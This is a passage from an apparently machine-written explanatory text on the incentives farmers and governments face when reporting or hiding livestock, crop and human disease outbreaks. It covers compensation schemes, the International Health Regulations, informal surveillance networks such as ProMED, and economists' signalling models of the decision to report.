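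Two months later, with eggs scarce and expensive, the department raised its payment for a laying hen from about $7 to about $17. Together, the two changes resemble the conditional scheme in the worked example, which pays farmers generously if they can show that they took care. But they provide little evidence about concealment, because H5N1 can kill most of the hens in a barn within days, and an egg company would struggle to hide tens of thousands of dead hens whichever rate the department paid.

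Farmers could more easily stay silent about infections in dairy cows. Laboratories confirmed H5N1 in American cattle in March 2024, but genetic evidence suggests that the virus had been spreading among them for months. Most infected cows recover, so the department did not order culls and had no culled animals to compensate farmers for. Many farmers chose not to test. A positive result could lead to movement restrictions and worry buyers, while farmers who did not test could wait for their cows to recover.

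In mid-2024 the department began paying farmers 90 percent of the estimated value of the milk lost from each sick cow. Farmers needed a positive test to claim, so those with many sick cows had a reason to test, but those with a few mild cases had little to gain. In December 2024 the department ordered a national programme of milk testing, which could find infected herds without relying on owners' reports. In the model's terms, the programme raised q after payment alone had proved too weak.

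### Culls in France

Lumpy skin disease, a viral infection that biting insects spread among cattle, appeared in mainland France in June 2025. It does not infect people. The government ordered the slaughter of every animal in any herd with a confirmed case and compensated the owners.

In December 2025 hundreds of farmers and supporters blocked the cull of about 200 cows in Ariège, in south-west France, and police used tear gas to clear a path for the vets. Two farming unions wanted the state to kill only infected animals and vaccinate the rest, while the largest union supported full culls. Protests against full culls continued into January 2026, when there was also anger over a trade agreement with South America.

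The dispute was only partly about the amount of money. A herd's market value does not replace bloodlines that a breeder may have spent decades developing. He may also think it unnecessary to kill healthy animals, as olive growers in southern Italy thought it unnecessary to fell healthy-looking trees when officials ordered them to. French officials blamed illegal cattle movements for some of the disease's longer jumps, though open protest is not evidence of concealment. An owner who expects to lose 200 animals because one is sick has a reason to move or sell some of them first.

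### Paying growers for early reports in Australia

Plant growers face a similar choice when they find an unfamiliar pest, because reporting it may lead the authorities to destroy the crop and forbid replanting. Australia's Emergency Plant Pest Response Deed, which took effect in 2005, sets the terms of a response in advance. Governments and plant industries decide together whether to eradicate a new pest, and they share the cost. Growers can then claim payments, called owner reimbursement costs, for losses that the eradication plan causes.

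The payment can cover a destroyed crop, the work of destroying it and income lost while the land must lie fallow. For an orchard, it can also account for the years before replacement trees bear fruit. The aim is to leave the grower neither better nor worse off. The payment covers more than most livestock payments do, but it does not normally cover lost markets or the losses of neighbours whose crops are not destroyed.

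Growers have an incentive to report early mainly because reimbursement depends on an approved eradication plan. Officials approve one only if they think they can still eliminate the pest at a reasonable cost. A grower may therefore receive compensation if they report the pest while it occupies one corner of a field, but nothing if they wait until it has spread across the district. The grower's industry must also have signed the deed.

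Industries pay between zero and 80 percent of the shared cost, depending on how much of the benefit goes to growers rather than the public. They often raise their share through a levy on production, which gives other growers a financial reason to want whoever finds a pest to report it early. A grower who finds an unfamiliar insect still cannot be sure of compensation, because the decision on whether to eradicate it comes after the report.

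## The 2005 health regulations and informal surveillance

Farmers and growers can often claim compensation when they lose animals or crops because of a report, but no comparable fund pays a government that loses exports or tourists because it reported an outbreak. Countries have relied instead on a treaty, the International Health Regulations, whose 1969 version was still in force during SARS and Thailand's bird flu epidemic.

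### The 1969 rules

WHO's *International Health Regulations* (1969) covered cholera, plague, smallpox and yellow fever. A health ministry that learned of a first case had 24 hours to notify WHO by telegram or telex. Smallpox was removed from the list after its eradication in the late 1970s, leaving three diseases. China therefore did not violate the regulations when it withheld information about SARS from WHO, and Thailand had no duty under them to report human cases of H5N1.

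Baker and Fidler (2006), in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, write that states frequently failed to notify WHO of even the listed diseases and routinely imposed excessive trade and travel restrictions on each other. Because the list was so short, a government could also avoid the duty to report by changing a diagnosis. Cholera was notifiable, for example, but the "gastroenteritis" in Indian official accounts was not.

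WHO could do little when a government stayed silent. According to Baker and Fidler, the treaty let WHO use only information that governments provided. The text is slightly looser, since one clause told WHO to share other information from its surveillance programme "when appropriate". But no government had to answer WHO's questions about a rumour, and WHO could investigate an outbreak only with the government's consent.

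### How informal surveillance works

While the treaty remained unchanged, several groups built systems that detected outbreaks without waiting for a ministry to report them. ProMED, the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, began in 1994 as a free email service run by specialists. Its team members in more than 24 countries find, review and post reports. The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which the Canadian government developed with WHO in the late 1990s, uses software to scan the news. HealthMap, started at Boston Children's Hospital in 2006, plots reports on a public map. Bahk, Scales and colleagues (2015) report in *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity* that HealthMap draws on more than 200,000 sources.

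| | ProMED | GPHIN | HealthMap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | First-hand accounts, local news, social media | News feeds in several languages | Online news, ProMED posts, official sites, users' reports |
| Filter | Moderators choose what to post | Software scores each story for relevance | Software searches hourly in 15 languages and sorts the results |
| Human check | Moderators review reports and add comments | Analysts review stories the software cannot settle | Staff check and correct the sorting |
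| Alert | Email and website | Messages to subscribers, including WHO | Public online map |

People still check the results because real outbreaks are rare among the stories that mention disease. Suppose software reads 10,000 stories a day, of which 20 describe a new outbreak. If it catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest, it produces 18 real alerts and about 200 false ones. A ministry would soon stop reading the alerts if it received all of them, but an analyst can discard most of the false ones in a morning.

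The systems also draw on one another's reports. HealthMap collects ProMED posts, and a ProMED post may summarise a newspaper article that HealthMap has already found, so three alerts can come from a single reporter.

### What they caught during SARS

GPHIN picked up Chinese news of a flu outbreak in late November 2002 and passed it to WHO. When WHO asked about it in December, the Chinese authorities replied that flu activity was normal for the season. The news may well have concerned ordinary flu, because only three people are known to have fallen ill with SARS in November. It is therefore doubtful that this was the first warning of SARS, although later accounts often treat it that way.

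ProMED's warning came much later but was less ambiguous. On 10 February 2003, 86 days after the first known case, it posted a question from an American doctor who had heard through an acquaintance's online chat room that people were dying in Guangzhou and hospitals had closed. WHO's first official report followed a day later (Tsai, Tseng and colleagues, 2013, *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks*). HealthMap did not yet exist.

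In both cases, an informal system could find only information that had already left Guangdong. Text messages about the disease had begun there just two days before the ProMED post.

### A test in place of a list

WHO had begun revising the treaty in 1995. It first considered asking countries to report syndromes, meaning groups of symptoms such as fever with bleeding, but dropped the idea when pilot studies showed it did not work. SARS gave the revision new urgency. Member states adopted the new regulations in May 2005, and they took effect in June 2007.

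Four diseases are always notifiable under the new rules, even if there is only one case: smallpox, polio, SARS and human flu caused by a new subtype. For other events, a government has to answer four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

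The government must notify WHO if the answer to any two of the four questions is yes. Under the fourth question, the likelihood of sanctions counts towards the duty to report an outbreak, even though it is also the main reason for hiding one.

Baker and Fidler describe a trial in which British investigators applied a draft of the test to 30 events from a 2003 bulletin for England and Wales. Twelve would have been reportable, including every event the investigators thought could become an international emergency. The trial was fairly easy because officials had already investigated and published all 30 events. A ministry has to answer the same questions early on, with little information and perhaps an export industry at stake.

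The 1969 treaty gave governments 24 hours to report a case of a disease it covered, such as cholera, counted from when the ministry heard of it. WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) gives a government 48 hours to assess an urgent event and then 24 hours to notify WHO, so a cholera report can now take longer than before. The 1969 treaty set no deadline for new diseases. If the 2005 rules had been in force and Guangdong's expert report of 27 January 2003 had reached the ministry that day, the first two questions would probably have required China to notify WHO by 30 January, more than a week before it did.

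The reporting deadline does not cover the time before a report reaches the capital. Baker and Fidler expected local and provincial offices to cause more delay than national ones. The regulations require countries to build up surveillance at those levels but provide no money for it. Countries had until 2012 to do this, with possible extensions to 2016.

### Asking a government about a rumour

WHO can now consider reports from sources other than the government concerned. Before acting on one, it must ask that government to verify it, and the government has 24 hours to reply with whatever information it has. If the government turns down WHO's offer to help assess the event, WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the risk is serious enough. Baker and Fidler thought this would reduce the incentive to hide outbreaks, because a government gains less from silence if it expects WHO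 to hear about the outbreak anyway.

A government that notifies WHO itself gets some confidentiality in return. WHO generally keeps such information from other countries until, for example, it has confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally or has declared an emergency. It can make the information public only if other information about the event is already public. A newspaper article or a ProMED post may therefore both alert WHO to an outbreak and allow it to publish what the government reported.

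The regulations give limited protection to people who tip off WHO. They require WHO to share the information it receives with member countries and allow it to keep a source confidential "only where it is duly justified". A doctor who approaches WHO directly cannot be certain that it will keep his name from his own ministry.

### Trade limits and no penalty

The regulations also limit the travel and trade restrictions that countries can impose in response to an outbreak. A country may go beyond WHO's advice, but its measures must not restrict traffic more than a reasonable alternative that would protect health equally well. If the measures delay travellers or goods for more than 24 hours, the country must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours. WHO can then ask it to reconsider.

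A country that ignores these rules, or hides an outbreak, faces no penalty under the treaty. States in a dispute can negotiate or ask WHO's Director-General to mediate, and arbitration is binding only on those that have accepted it. Governments have continued to impose restrictions that WHO advised against. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization’s International Health Regulations (2005)* argues that this makes it rational for a poor country to keep quiet and hope an outbreak dies out.

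The same article opposes punishing countries that fail to comply, arguing that punishment would encourage them to suppress information, and proposes paying the weakest countries to comply. The objection to punishment is only partly convincing. A fine for concealment, if anyone could enforce it, would give a government that has just found an outbreak more reason to report it. The objection is stronger for a government that has already missed the deadline, because a late report would reveal that it had broken the rules. Payment avoids this problem, but someone would have to fund it every year, including years without outbreaks.

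Member states later amended the regulations, and the current text dates from September 2025, according to WHO.

### ProMED against WHO, 2003 to 2009

Tsai and colleagues compared when ProMED and WHO first reported the same bird flu and H1N1 outbreaks between 2003 and mid-2009. Across 322 pairs of reports, ProMED was ahead by an average of 4.09 days, with a range from 54 days ahead of WHO to 37 days behind.

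The researchers found 423 pairs but excluded 101 in which ProMED had taken its report from WHO. Excluding them makes sense for a study of independent sources, but it removes cases in which WHO was first. If those pairs are counted as ties, ProMED's average lead falls to about 3.1 days.

The yearly figures from Tsai and colleagues give little support to their view that the 2005 regulations narrowed the gap. The average gap fell from 17.9 days in 2003 to 4.3 in 2004, before countries had adopted the new rules, and then stayed between 2.8 and 5.4 days. In their regression, the odds of a gap longer than three days rose with each later year. Alarm over SARS more plausibly explains the early drop, although the 2003 average may also reflect a few unusual cases.

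The researchers also compared the gap with civil liberties scores from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political freedom. They expected a longer gap in freer countries, and found one:

| Civil liberties | Average ProMED lead |
|---|---|
| Free | 6.33 days |
| Partly free | 3.87 days |
| Not free | 3.17 days |

After adjustment for other factors, the odds of a gap longer than three days were about ten times as high in countries rated free as in countries rated not free. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 65.

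In an unfree country, a short gap between the first public report of an outbreak and WHO's confirmation does not show openness. Suppose that in a free country a newspaper reports an outbreak on day 5 and WHO confirms it on day 11. In a censored country, the first rumour gets out on day 60 and WHO confirms the outbreak on day 62. The censored country has the shorter gap, though the world hears of its outbreak more than seven weeks later. SARS would count as promptly reported on this measure because its gap was one day, even though nearly three months had passed before the first public report.

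### The 111 outbreaks of 2012

Bahk and colleagues looked at a wider range of diseases over a shorter period. From June to December 2012, they collected the first online reports of 170 outbreaks from governments and international bodies, and searched HealthMap for earlier or later informal reports of each. They found matches for 111, with official reports coming a median of 1.26 days after informal ones.

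Informal sources were the first to report 70 percent of the matched outbreaks. In one case, the BBC reported seven people with Legionnaires' disease in Stoke-on-Trent, England, 31 minutes before the Health Protection Agency published the same number. In another, a local news site reported a Marburg virus outbreak in Uganda two days before WHO did.

Officials sometimes used the extra time to gather more information. In 61 percent of pairs the two reports contained the same information, but where the official report contained more, it came a median of 6.8 days later. It often gave laboratory results where the news had reported only suspected cases. Delays were not significantly longer for more severe diseases, which is mildly reassuring, though HealthMap's staff had devised the severity scale and nobody had properly validated it.

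Earlier studies had found gaps of 16, 10 and 4 days, which Bahk and colleagues interpret as a steady improvement. Part of that improvement may come from a change in what researchers counted. Tsai and colleagues used the dates of WHO's outbreak bulletins, whereas the 2012 study accepted any official website, Facebook page or Twitter account, and a ministry can post on Twitter long before WHO publishes a bulletin.

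### What a gap of 30 hours means

If cases double every seven days, a delay of 1.26 days leads to about 13 percent more cases. That increase is worth avoiding, but the delay is much shorter than the weeks lost in Guangdong or Thailand. This could suggest that informal surveillance had become almost redundant by 2012.

The studies cannot support that conclusion, because both included only outbreaks that officials eventually announced. They therefore excluded any outbreak that a government successfully hid. An outbreak that spread for months before anyone noticed could appear only as two late reports a day apart.

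A small gap might even result from informal surveillance. A health minister who expects newspapers to report an outbreak tomorrow has good reason to announce it today, and the more reliably this happens, the smaller the measured gap becomes. Faster official websites would also shrink the gap, and the data from 2012 do not separate the two effects.

Informal sources also missed 59 of the 170 outbreaks in the 2012 collection. If officials are counted as the first to report those, they were first for about 54 percent of the total. That figure overstates the officials' share, because the collection included no outbreaks known only from informal sources.

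### False alarms and silent newspapers

Neither study measured how often informal reports are wrong, because each looked only at outbreaks with an official report. Mistakes do occur. On 5 October 2026, for example, ProMED's home page listed a post withdrawing the suspicion that a fatal pneumonia case in Irkutsk, Russia, was pneumonic plague. An unfounded plague rumour can empty hotels before anyone corrects it. WHO must check with the government first, which limits the damage from its own alerts, but newspapers and importers have no such duty.

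Software that scans the news also depends on what the news reports. When Guangdong's propaganda bureau stopped coverage of SARS in February 2003, it cut off GPHIN's main source. ProMED depends less on newspapers because it accepts first-hand accounts and lets people send them anonymously, but it still needs someone willing to write.

### The Saudi posting of 2012

Ali Mohamed Zaki, an Egyptian virologist at a private hospital in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, found a coronavirus while investigating the death of a 60-year-old man in June 2012. He sent a sample to a laboratory in the Netherlands, which established that the virus was new. ProMED published his report on 20 September. The virus was later named Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus (MERS-CoV).

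Doctors in London were then treating a man from Qatar with an unexplained lung infection. They read about the Jeddah case, tested their patient and found almost the same virus. Britain notified WHO within two days of Zaki's post. Without the post, the doctors would probably have taken longer to connect the two patients.

Zaki lost his job and went back to Egypt. He said the hospital had dismissed him under pressure from the Saudi health ministry, which objected that he had sent the sample abroad without permission. A ministry has a legitimate interest in knowing where dangerous viruses go, and in hearing of new ones before the rest of the world does. But a virologist elsewhere in the region who followed the case would have learned that publishing could end his career.

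Anonymity would hardly have helped him. Only a few people knew of the patient, and a moderator needs to know who is claiming to have found a new virus before deciding whether to believe the claim.

### Who pays for the alarm

ProMED provided its reports for free for almost 30 years. In *Important Updates to ProMED* (2023), the International Society for Infectious Diseases (ISID), the charity that runs it, announced that the service was in "dire financial straits". An appeal for $1 million had raised $20,000, or roughly $1 for each of the approximately 20,000 subscribers MacKinnon reports in *Statement on the future of ProMED*. Donors preferred to fund new projects and assumed that governments would cover the running costs, while some governments and companies copied ProMED's data without paying.

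ISID shut off the feeds that others were copying, limited searches to the previous month's posts and announced paid subscriptions. In August 2023, 21 moderators protested that nobody had consulted them and that their pay was overdue, according to *Organization behind ProMed defends move* (2023). The subscriptions came with a new website in April 2025, and from 16 May ProMED let non-paying users read five full posts a month. A clinic that cannot afford a subscription may therefore see a warning's title but not be able to read the warning. In *31 Years Strong and Still Growing*, ProMED acknowledged that many users were upset but said it had exhausted every other option.

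Government funding has its own risks. Canada kept funding GPHIN, but managers at its public health agency tightened control over alerts, and the network issued none between May 2019 and August 2020. Its analysts still mentioned the Wuhan pneumonia in their daily reports to Canadian officials.

BEACON is a newer, free system that uses software to search regional newspapers, radio and social media. Trained analysts verify the results before sending an alert. Boston 25 News' *‘Translates into lives saved’* (2026) reports that Boston University's centre for emerging infectious diseases runs BEACON with analysts in 13 countries, and that it covered more than a thousand outbreaks in its first year. In *Reviewing a Harrowing Year for Outbreaks*, Davis (2026) describes BEACON's director presenting preliminary evidence from the system of the first known case of a cat infecting a person with bird flu.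 Nobody has yet published a comparison of BEACON's speed or error rate with ProMED's.

John Brownstein, one of HealthMap's founders, does not think automated systems can replace ProMED. In an article carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, he said ProMED was not always the fastest but provided context that a news report would not.

WHO, which has to follow up these alerts with governments, is short of money too. The United States left the organisation in early 2026, and WHO cut its programme budget for 2026 and 2027 by 9 percent, to about $6.2 billion, according to Mediafax's *De la Ebola la hantavirus*. An epidemiologist quoted there said the cuts had directly weakened disease surveillance.

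## Models of a government's decision to report

The 2005 regulations do not compensate governments for the trade they lose by reporting or penalise them for failing to report, so economists and political scientists have tried to work out when reporting would be in a government's own interest. They usually start with the examples of India and Peru, which reported openly and lost a great deal of money.

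### Plague in Surat and cholera in Peru

On 20 September 1994 a hospital in Surat, in western India, admitted seven patients with what looked like pneumonia. Two died within a day. Their sputum contained rod-shaped bacteria resembling those that cause plague, but laboratory confirmation would have taken a week, and officials decided to declare an outbreak without waiting.

Cash and Narasimhan, in *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*, describe the reaction to plague in India. As many as 500,000 people fled the area. Within a week, countries across Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean had stopped flights to and from India. Bangladesh, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates stopped importing Indian food, and Italy barred all Indian goods, although WHO had asked countries not to restrict travel or trade. Peru and Vietnam had more confirmed cases of plague than India in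 1993 and 1994 but faced no restrictions.

Indian officials counted 876 cases and 52 deaths, using a deliberately broad definition. A WHO team later found evidence of a limited outbreak in Surat but no cases in India's major cities. An Indian public health institute reported that no case met WHO's laboratory standard.

Most estimates put India's losses from the outbreak at over $2 billion. This rough figure does not separate losses caused by foreign bans from those caused by panic at home. Cash and Narasimhan also cite a loss of at least 2.2 million tourists. That seems too high, because India was receiving only about two million foreign tourists a year.

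On 29 January 1991, Peru's health ministry heard of a rise in gastroenteritis on the coast north of Lima, and its investigators identified cholera. Neighbouring countries immediately banned Peruvian food. In *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, Malani and Laxminarayan (2007) put the loss in food sales and tourism at $790 million, far more than the epidemic cost Peru in health care and lost work. This figure, which they took from an earlier book, also combines losses from official bans with losses from the choices of individual tourists and shoppers.

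Both totals probably overstate the cost of reporting, because they include losses caused by the disease itself. Neither government could have stayed silent for long. The media were already covering the Surat outbreak by 23 September. Peru had 1,859 people in hospital with suspected cholera between 24 January and 9 February, and the disease went on to infect more than a million people in Latin America. Still, a health minister elsewhere would have noticed the size of the losses, and Cash and Narasimhan expected other countries to become more reluctant to report. South Africa faced similar travel bans after it reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in 2021.

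### The signalling model

Malani and Laxminarayan model the decision as a game between a government, its trading partners and WHO. They published the final version as *Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks* (2011). It is a signalling game, meaning that one player has private information and the others draw conclusions from what that player does. The game runs as follows:

1. The government decides how much to spend on looking for outbreaks. WHO may subsidise this.
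2. An outbreak may occur. Only the government sees the test result, which may be wrong.
3. If the result is positive, the government reports it or stays silent.
4. After a report, WHO sends medical help and the trading partners impose sanctions that cost the country S. If there is no report, WHO sends nothing, but the partners may still impose sanctions, R, because they suspect an outbreak.
5. The outbreak either dies out or grows into an epidemic. Medical help makes an epidemic less likely.

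Let a be the probability that a positive result is correct. A real outbreak becomes an epidemic with probability e₀ without help and e₁ with it, and an epidemic costs the government Y. Reporting then has an expected cost of S + a × e₁ × Y, while silence costs R + a × e₀ × Y. The government reports if

S − R < a × (e₀ − e₁) × Y.

The government reports if the extra sanctions cost less than the help is worth. Y depends on how much the government cares about its people. In a draft with the same title by Laxminarayan and Malani (2006), a government can count only part of its population's losses. A government that counts half of them will tolerate only half as much in extra sanctions before it prefers not to report.

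The trading partners choose their sanctions after seeing whether the government reports an outbreak. They weigh the trade they would lose against the risk of importing the disease, and ignore what the reporting country loses. Their sanctions are therefore heavier than the two sides would choose together. They might promise in advance to be lenient, but once the government has reported, they have no reason to keep the promise.

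### Sanctions on silent countries

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an epidemic would cost the government 1,000, that help cuts the probability of one from 0.5 to 0.2, and that a positive test is right 60 percent of the time. The last two rows of the table use a test that is right 90 percent of the time.

| | Sanctions after a report (S) | Sanctions on silence (R) | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Choice |
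|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners react only to reports | 200 | 0 | 320 | 300 | Stay silent |
| Partners also act on suspicion | 200 | 50 | 320 | 350 | Report |
| Better test | 300 | 20 | 480 | 470 | Stay silent |
| Better test and a rumour | 310 | 60 | 490 | 510 | Report |

In the first row, the government loses slightly less by staying silent. In the second, importers have begun to avoid countries they suspect of having an undetected or hidden outbreak. The government loses 50 even if it says nothing, so the loss from reporting is smaller by comparison. Sanctions can therefore encourage reporting, provided they also fall on silent countries.

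Such sanctions do exist. In January 2004, for example, Japan banned Thai chicken before there was any laboratory result. According to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*, tourism fell throughout Africa after the Ebola epidemic, including in countries without the disease.

Malani and Laxminarayan's own list of examples is less convincing. They count any sanction imposed before a disease starts spreading between people as a sanction on suspicion, so the list includes the losses that bird flu caused in Thailand. But most of those losses came after Thailand had announced that poultry were infected, so for the ministers deciding whether to announce it, they were sanctions for reporting.

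Honest countries that have nothing to report also suffer when importers are suspicious. The two economists suggest that WHO could offer to audit a country's surveillance and confirm that its risk is low. The safest countries would accept first, to escape the sanctions. Importers would then become more suspicious of the remaining countries, so the safest of those would want an audit too, and eventually only the riskiest would refuse. Importers would have to trust the auditors, and the audits would have to be repeated, because a disease-free country can have an outbreak a few months later.

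### Why a better test can discourage reporting

In the third row of the table, the better test makes help more valuable, because it is less likely to be wasted on a false alarm. But importers also react more strongly to a report, since it now almost certainly means disease. They worry less about countries that stay silent, because a good test would probably have found any outbreak. The gap between the two kinds of sanctions grows from 150 to 280, while the value of the help rises only from 180 to 270, so the government goes back to staying silent.

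This outcome depends on how strongly importers react. If sanctions after a report had risen only to 250, reporting would cost 430 and the government would still report. Malani and Laxminarayan stress that better tests may, but need not, reduce reporting. They also think health agencies focus too much on tests that miss fewer outbreaks and too little on tests that give fewer false alarms. A false alarm is particularly bad for a government that reports honestly, because the government suffers the sanctions but has no outbreak for the medical help to control.

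Rumours are less likely than better tests to discourage reporting, because a government cannot withhold them. In the fourth row, newspapers mention unexplained deaths, and importers again become wary of the country that has not reported. The rumour adds little to the sanctions that follow a report, since importers would already know of the outbreak. Informal surveillance has this effect even when it is unreliable. However, Malani and Laxminarayan could not show that more accurate rumours always increase reporting, because they can also lead to heavier sanctions on countries that report.

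### Choosing to look less

A government that expects to suffer for reporting an outbreak also has less reason to look for one. Suppose, in the second row of the table, there is a 4 percent chance of an outbreak each year, and a new surveillance system would raise the chance of detecting it from 50 to 75 percent. A real outbreak costs the country 550 on average if it goes undetected, and 400 if the government detects and reports it. The system is therefore worth 0.04 × 0.25 × 150 = 1.5 a year to the government. Without sanctions, it would be worth 3.

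In the first row, where the government would not report anyway, the system is worth nothing to it. This is because the model assumes that a government can do nothing about an outbreak without WHO's help. A real health ministry can isolate patients or warn doctors without telling anyone abroad, so it would still have some reason to look for outbreaks.

In the 2006 draft, donor subsidies for surveillance mainly replace money that the government would have spent itself. In a companion model, which the two economists summarise in Resources (2009), a research institute's magazine, countries invest least in looking for diseases that spread very fast or very slowly, because early detection makes less difference to either. Countries invest more if they can control the diseases they find, though this ability can also make them careless about prevention. The economists suggest making sanctions proportional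 to the size of the outbreak when it is reported, so that a government gains by finding it while it is small.

### WHO's power to publish

*Empowered by Information* (Ge 2025) models how a government's decision to report changes when WHO can publish information without its consent, a power WHO gained under the 2005 regulations. The players are the leader of the country with the outbreak, WHO, and a group of powerful states such as the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Only the leader and WHO know whether the outbreak is severe. The leader decides whether to report, WHO decides whether to publish, and the powerful states then choose how much help to send and how strict to make their travel and trade bans.

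Other countries' response depends on α, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely they are tied to the country with the outbreak. If they are certain the outbreak is severe, they send help worth (1 + α)/γ and impose bans that cost the country (1 − α)/λ, where γ and λ reflect how expensive help and bans are for them. They send more help to a close partner and impose milder bans on it because its losses also hurt them.

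In an example with γ = 4 and λ = 2, a severe outbreak causes a country a loss of 100 if there is no outside response. If a closely tied country (α = 0.8) reports, it gains 45 from help and loses 10 from bans. Reporting reduces its loss to 65, so it reports whatever WHO does. An isolated country (α = 0.2) would gain 30 from help and lose 40 from bans. Reporting would raise its loss to 110, so it does not report as long as WHO cannot publish.

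If WHO can publish, the isolated country suffers the same bans when it stays silent and is also embarrassed by being contradicted, so it reports. Before the reform, WHO had a lot to lose by overriding a government, such as that government's cooperation in later outbreaks. Ge treats the reform as reducing these losses and predicts that it increased reporting mainly by isolated countries. These countries also fare worst, because they now face strict bans and receive little help.

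The prediction assumes that WHO knows about the outbreak. If its only evidence is a newspaper story, as with the flu reports from China in November 2002, its power to publish is a much weaker threat.

To test the prediction, Ge counted reports in Disease Outbreak News, WHO's public bulletin, for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019. Ge treated a country as isolated if it voted very differently from the United States at the United Nations. After 2005, reports on isolated countries increased relative to those on other countries. Reports on countries that voted differently from China or Russia showed no such increase, which suggests that governments worried mainly about Western bans.

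The bulletin is an imperfect measure because it records what WHO published. After the reform, WHO could publish without a government's consent, so the number of reports could have risen even if governments had not become more open. Ge found the same pattern after removing reports that gave no sign of government cooperation, which answers much of this objection. The size of the effect is less certain, because the estimate rises from 0.07 to 0.33 when Ge adds control variables and allows each country its own long-term trend.

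Ge dates the reform to 2005, although the regulations took effect in 2007, arguing that SARS had already shown governments that WHO might publish without their approval. That is plausible, but dating the reform this early makes it hard to separate the effect of the new legal power from the effect of the alarm SARS had caused.

### Meningitis reports from 54 African countries

Laxminarayan and colleagues tested more directly whether governments respond to incentives. They used the numbers of meningitis cases that 54 African countries reported to WHO between 1966 and 2002, a period in which the consequences of reporting changed twice.

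The first change followed an outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. From 1988 Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, but the vaccine then cost about $55, more than many could afford. Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where the disease was common, so a government that reported cases could make the pilgrimage harder for its citizens.

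The second change followed a large epidemic in sub-Saharan Africa in 1996. WHO set up a group to supply subsidised vaccine to countries that could show that weekly cases in a district had passed a set threshold. A government now had to report cases to get the vaccine.

The researchers looked at whether a country reported any cases in a given year. Compared with the trend before 1988, an additional 5 percent of countries stopped reporting each year under the Saudi rule. Under the vaccine programme, an additional 6.2 percent started reporting each year. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, did not change significantly in either period.

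The fall after 1988 was steepest in countries outside the "meningitis belt" of 21 countries with a history of large epidemics. This makes sense if governments were hiding cases, because a country that has reported thousands cannot credibly claim to have none. The total number of reported cases did not fall significantly, so the countries that stopped reporting cases probably had small outbreaks.

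There are several other possible explanations:

- **Vaccination may have prevented outbreaks.** If the Saudi rule had done this, reporting should also have fallen sharply in the countries with most cases, and it did not. The later vaccine programme should then have reduced the number of countries reporting, but that number rose.
- **Countries may have become better at counting.** WHO introduced a standard reporting method along with the vaccine programme. The researchers expected it to help most inside the meningitis belt, yet reporting rose more outside it.
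- **The epidemic may simply have ended.** Meningitis epidemics in Africa recur every 5 to 12 years, and the number of countries reporting peaked in 1987, so some decline was likely under any policy. This is a serious objection to the first result, but not to the second, because reporting kept rising after the epidemic year of 1996.

The evidence that vaccine encouraged reporting is stronger than the evidence that the Saudi rule discouraged it. When the researchers compared meningitis directly with measles, the rise after 1996 remained clear, but the fall after 1988 shrank to 3.4 percent a year and was only marginally significant. The fall was larger in Muslim countries, as one would expect, but the study counted a country as Muslim if more than 1 percent of its people were Muslim, which left only about six countries for comparison.

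The Saudi rule was also a milder penalty than the bans on Indian and Peruvian goods, so an offer of vaccine may not be enough to get a government to report when trade is at stake. WHO now keeps a stockpile of cholera vaccine for countries with outbreaks, but *Epidemiology of Cholera in the Philippines* reports that fear of trade and travel sanctions still deters accurate reporting in that country. *Influences of community engagement and health system strengthening for cholera control* notes similar pressures in many countries and adds that governments see cholera as a sign of backwardness.

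### What the models leave out

Both models treat a country as a single decision-maker, but the governments of China during SARS and Thailand during its bird flu epidemic were divided. Trade sanctions fall mainly on exporters, who may have influence with ministers, while medical help goes to patients, who usually do not. A report can therefore be worthwhile for the country as a whole but disastrous for the official who has to sign it.

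In *A model of reporting and controlling outbreaks by public health agencies*, Saak and Hennessy (2016) model a local health agency that can notify a state or federal agency of a suspected outbreak and ask for resources to investigate and contain it. The higher agency may not have the capacity to grant every request, so a local agency that reports may not get help.

The models also reduce reporting to a yes-or-no choice. China, Thailand and Indonesia all eventually reported, but late, and even a short delay can protect some trade. The political scientist Catherine Worsnop has used statistics to study the link between trade barriers and reporting delays.

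The government's decision also depends on whether other countries would impose sanctions if a hidden outbreak grew into an epidemic. The 2007 version of the signalling model assumes that they would not sanction a country that already has an epidemic, which is hard to reconcile with Peru's experience. The 2006 draft assumes that they would. If an epidemic brought sanctions worth another 200, silence in the first row of the table would cost 360 and reporting 344, so the government would report even if importers never acted on suspicion.

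Finally, the government and its partners play the game only once. Real governments deal with the same importers for decades, and if one hides an outbreak, others may not believe its next denial. Malani and Laxminarayan say that researchers should examine repeated play before drawing serious conclusions for policy. A reputation for honesty could make reporting more attractive, but only to officials who expect to be in office when the next outbreak comes.

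## Xylella in Apulia, 2013 to 2026

*Xylella fastidiosa* is a bacterium that lives in the xylem, the vessels that carry water up through a plant. It multiplies until it blocks them, and the leaves and branches dry out. In the Americas it has long damaged grapevines and citrus trees. Its first major outbreak in Europe was in Apulia (Puglia in Italian), the region in the heel of Italy that produced nearly 40 percent of the country's olive oil.

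Economists' models of outbreak reporting mostly end soon after the government reports an outbreak. Italy reported quickly, notifying the European Commission and the other member states on 21 October 2013, the month researchers identified the bacterium, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 5 September 2019* (2019). The disease then spread for years while growers, activists and courts delayed the felling meant to contain it.

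### Why healthy-looking trees had to go

The meadow spittlebug, an insect that feeds on xylem sap, carries the bacterium from tree to tree. According to *Modelling plant disease spread and containment*, no treatment cures an infected tree in the field, and felling is the only effective way to stop it from infecting others.

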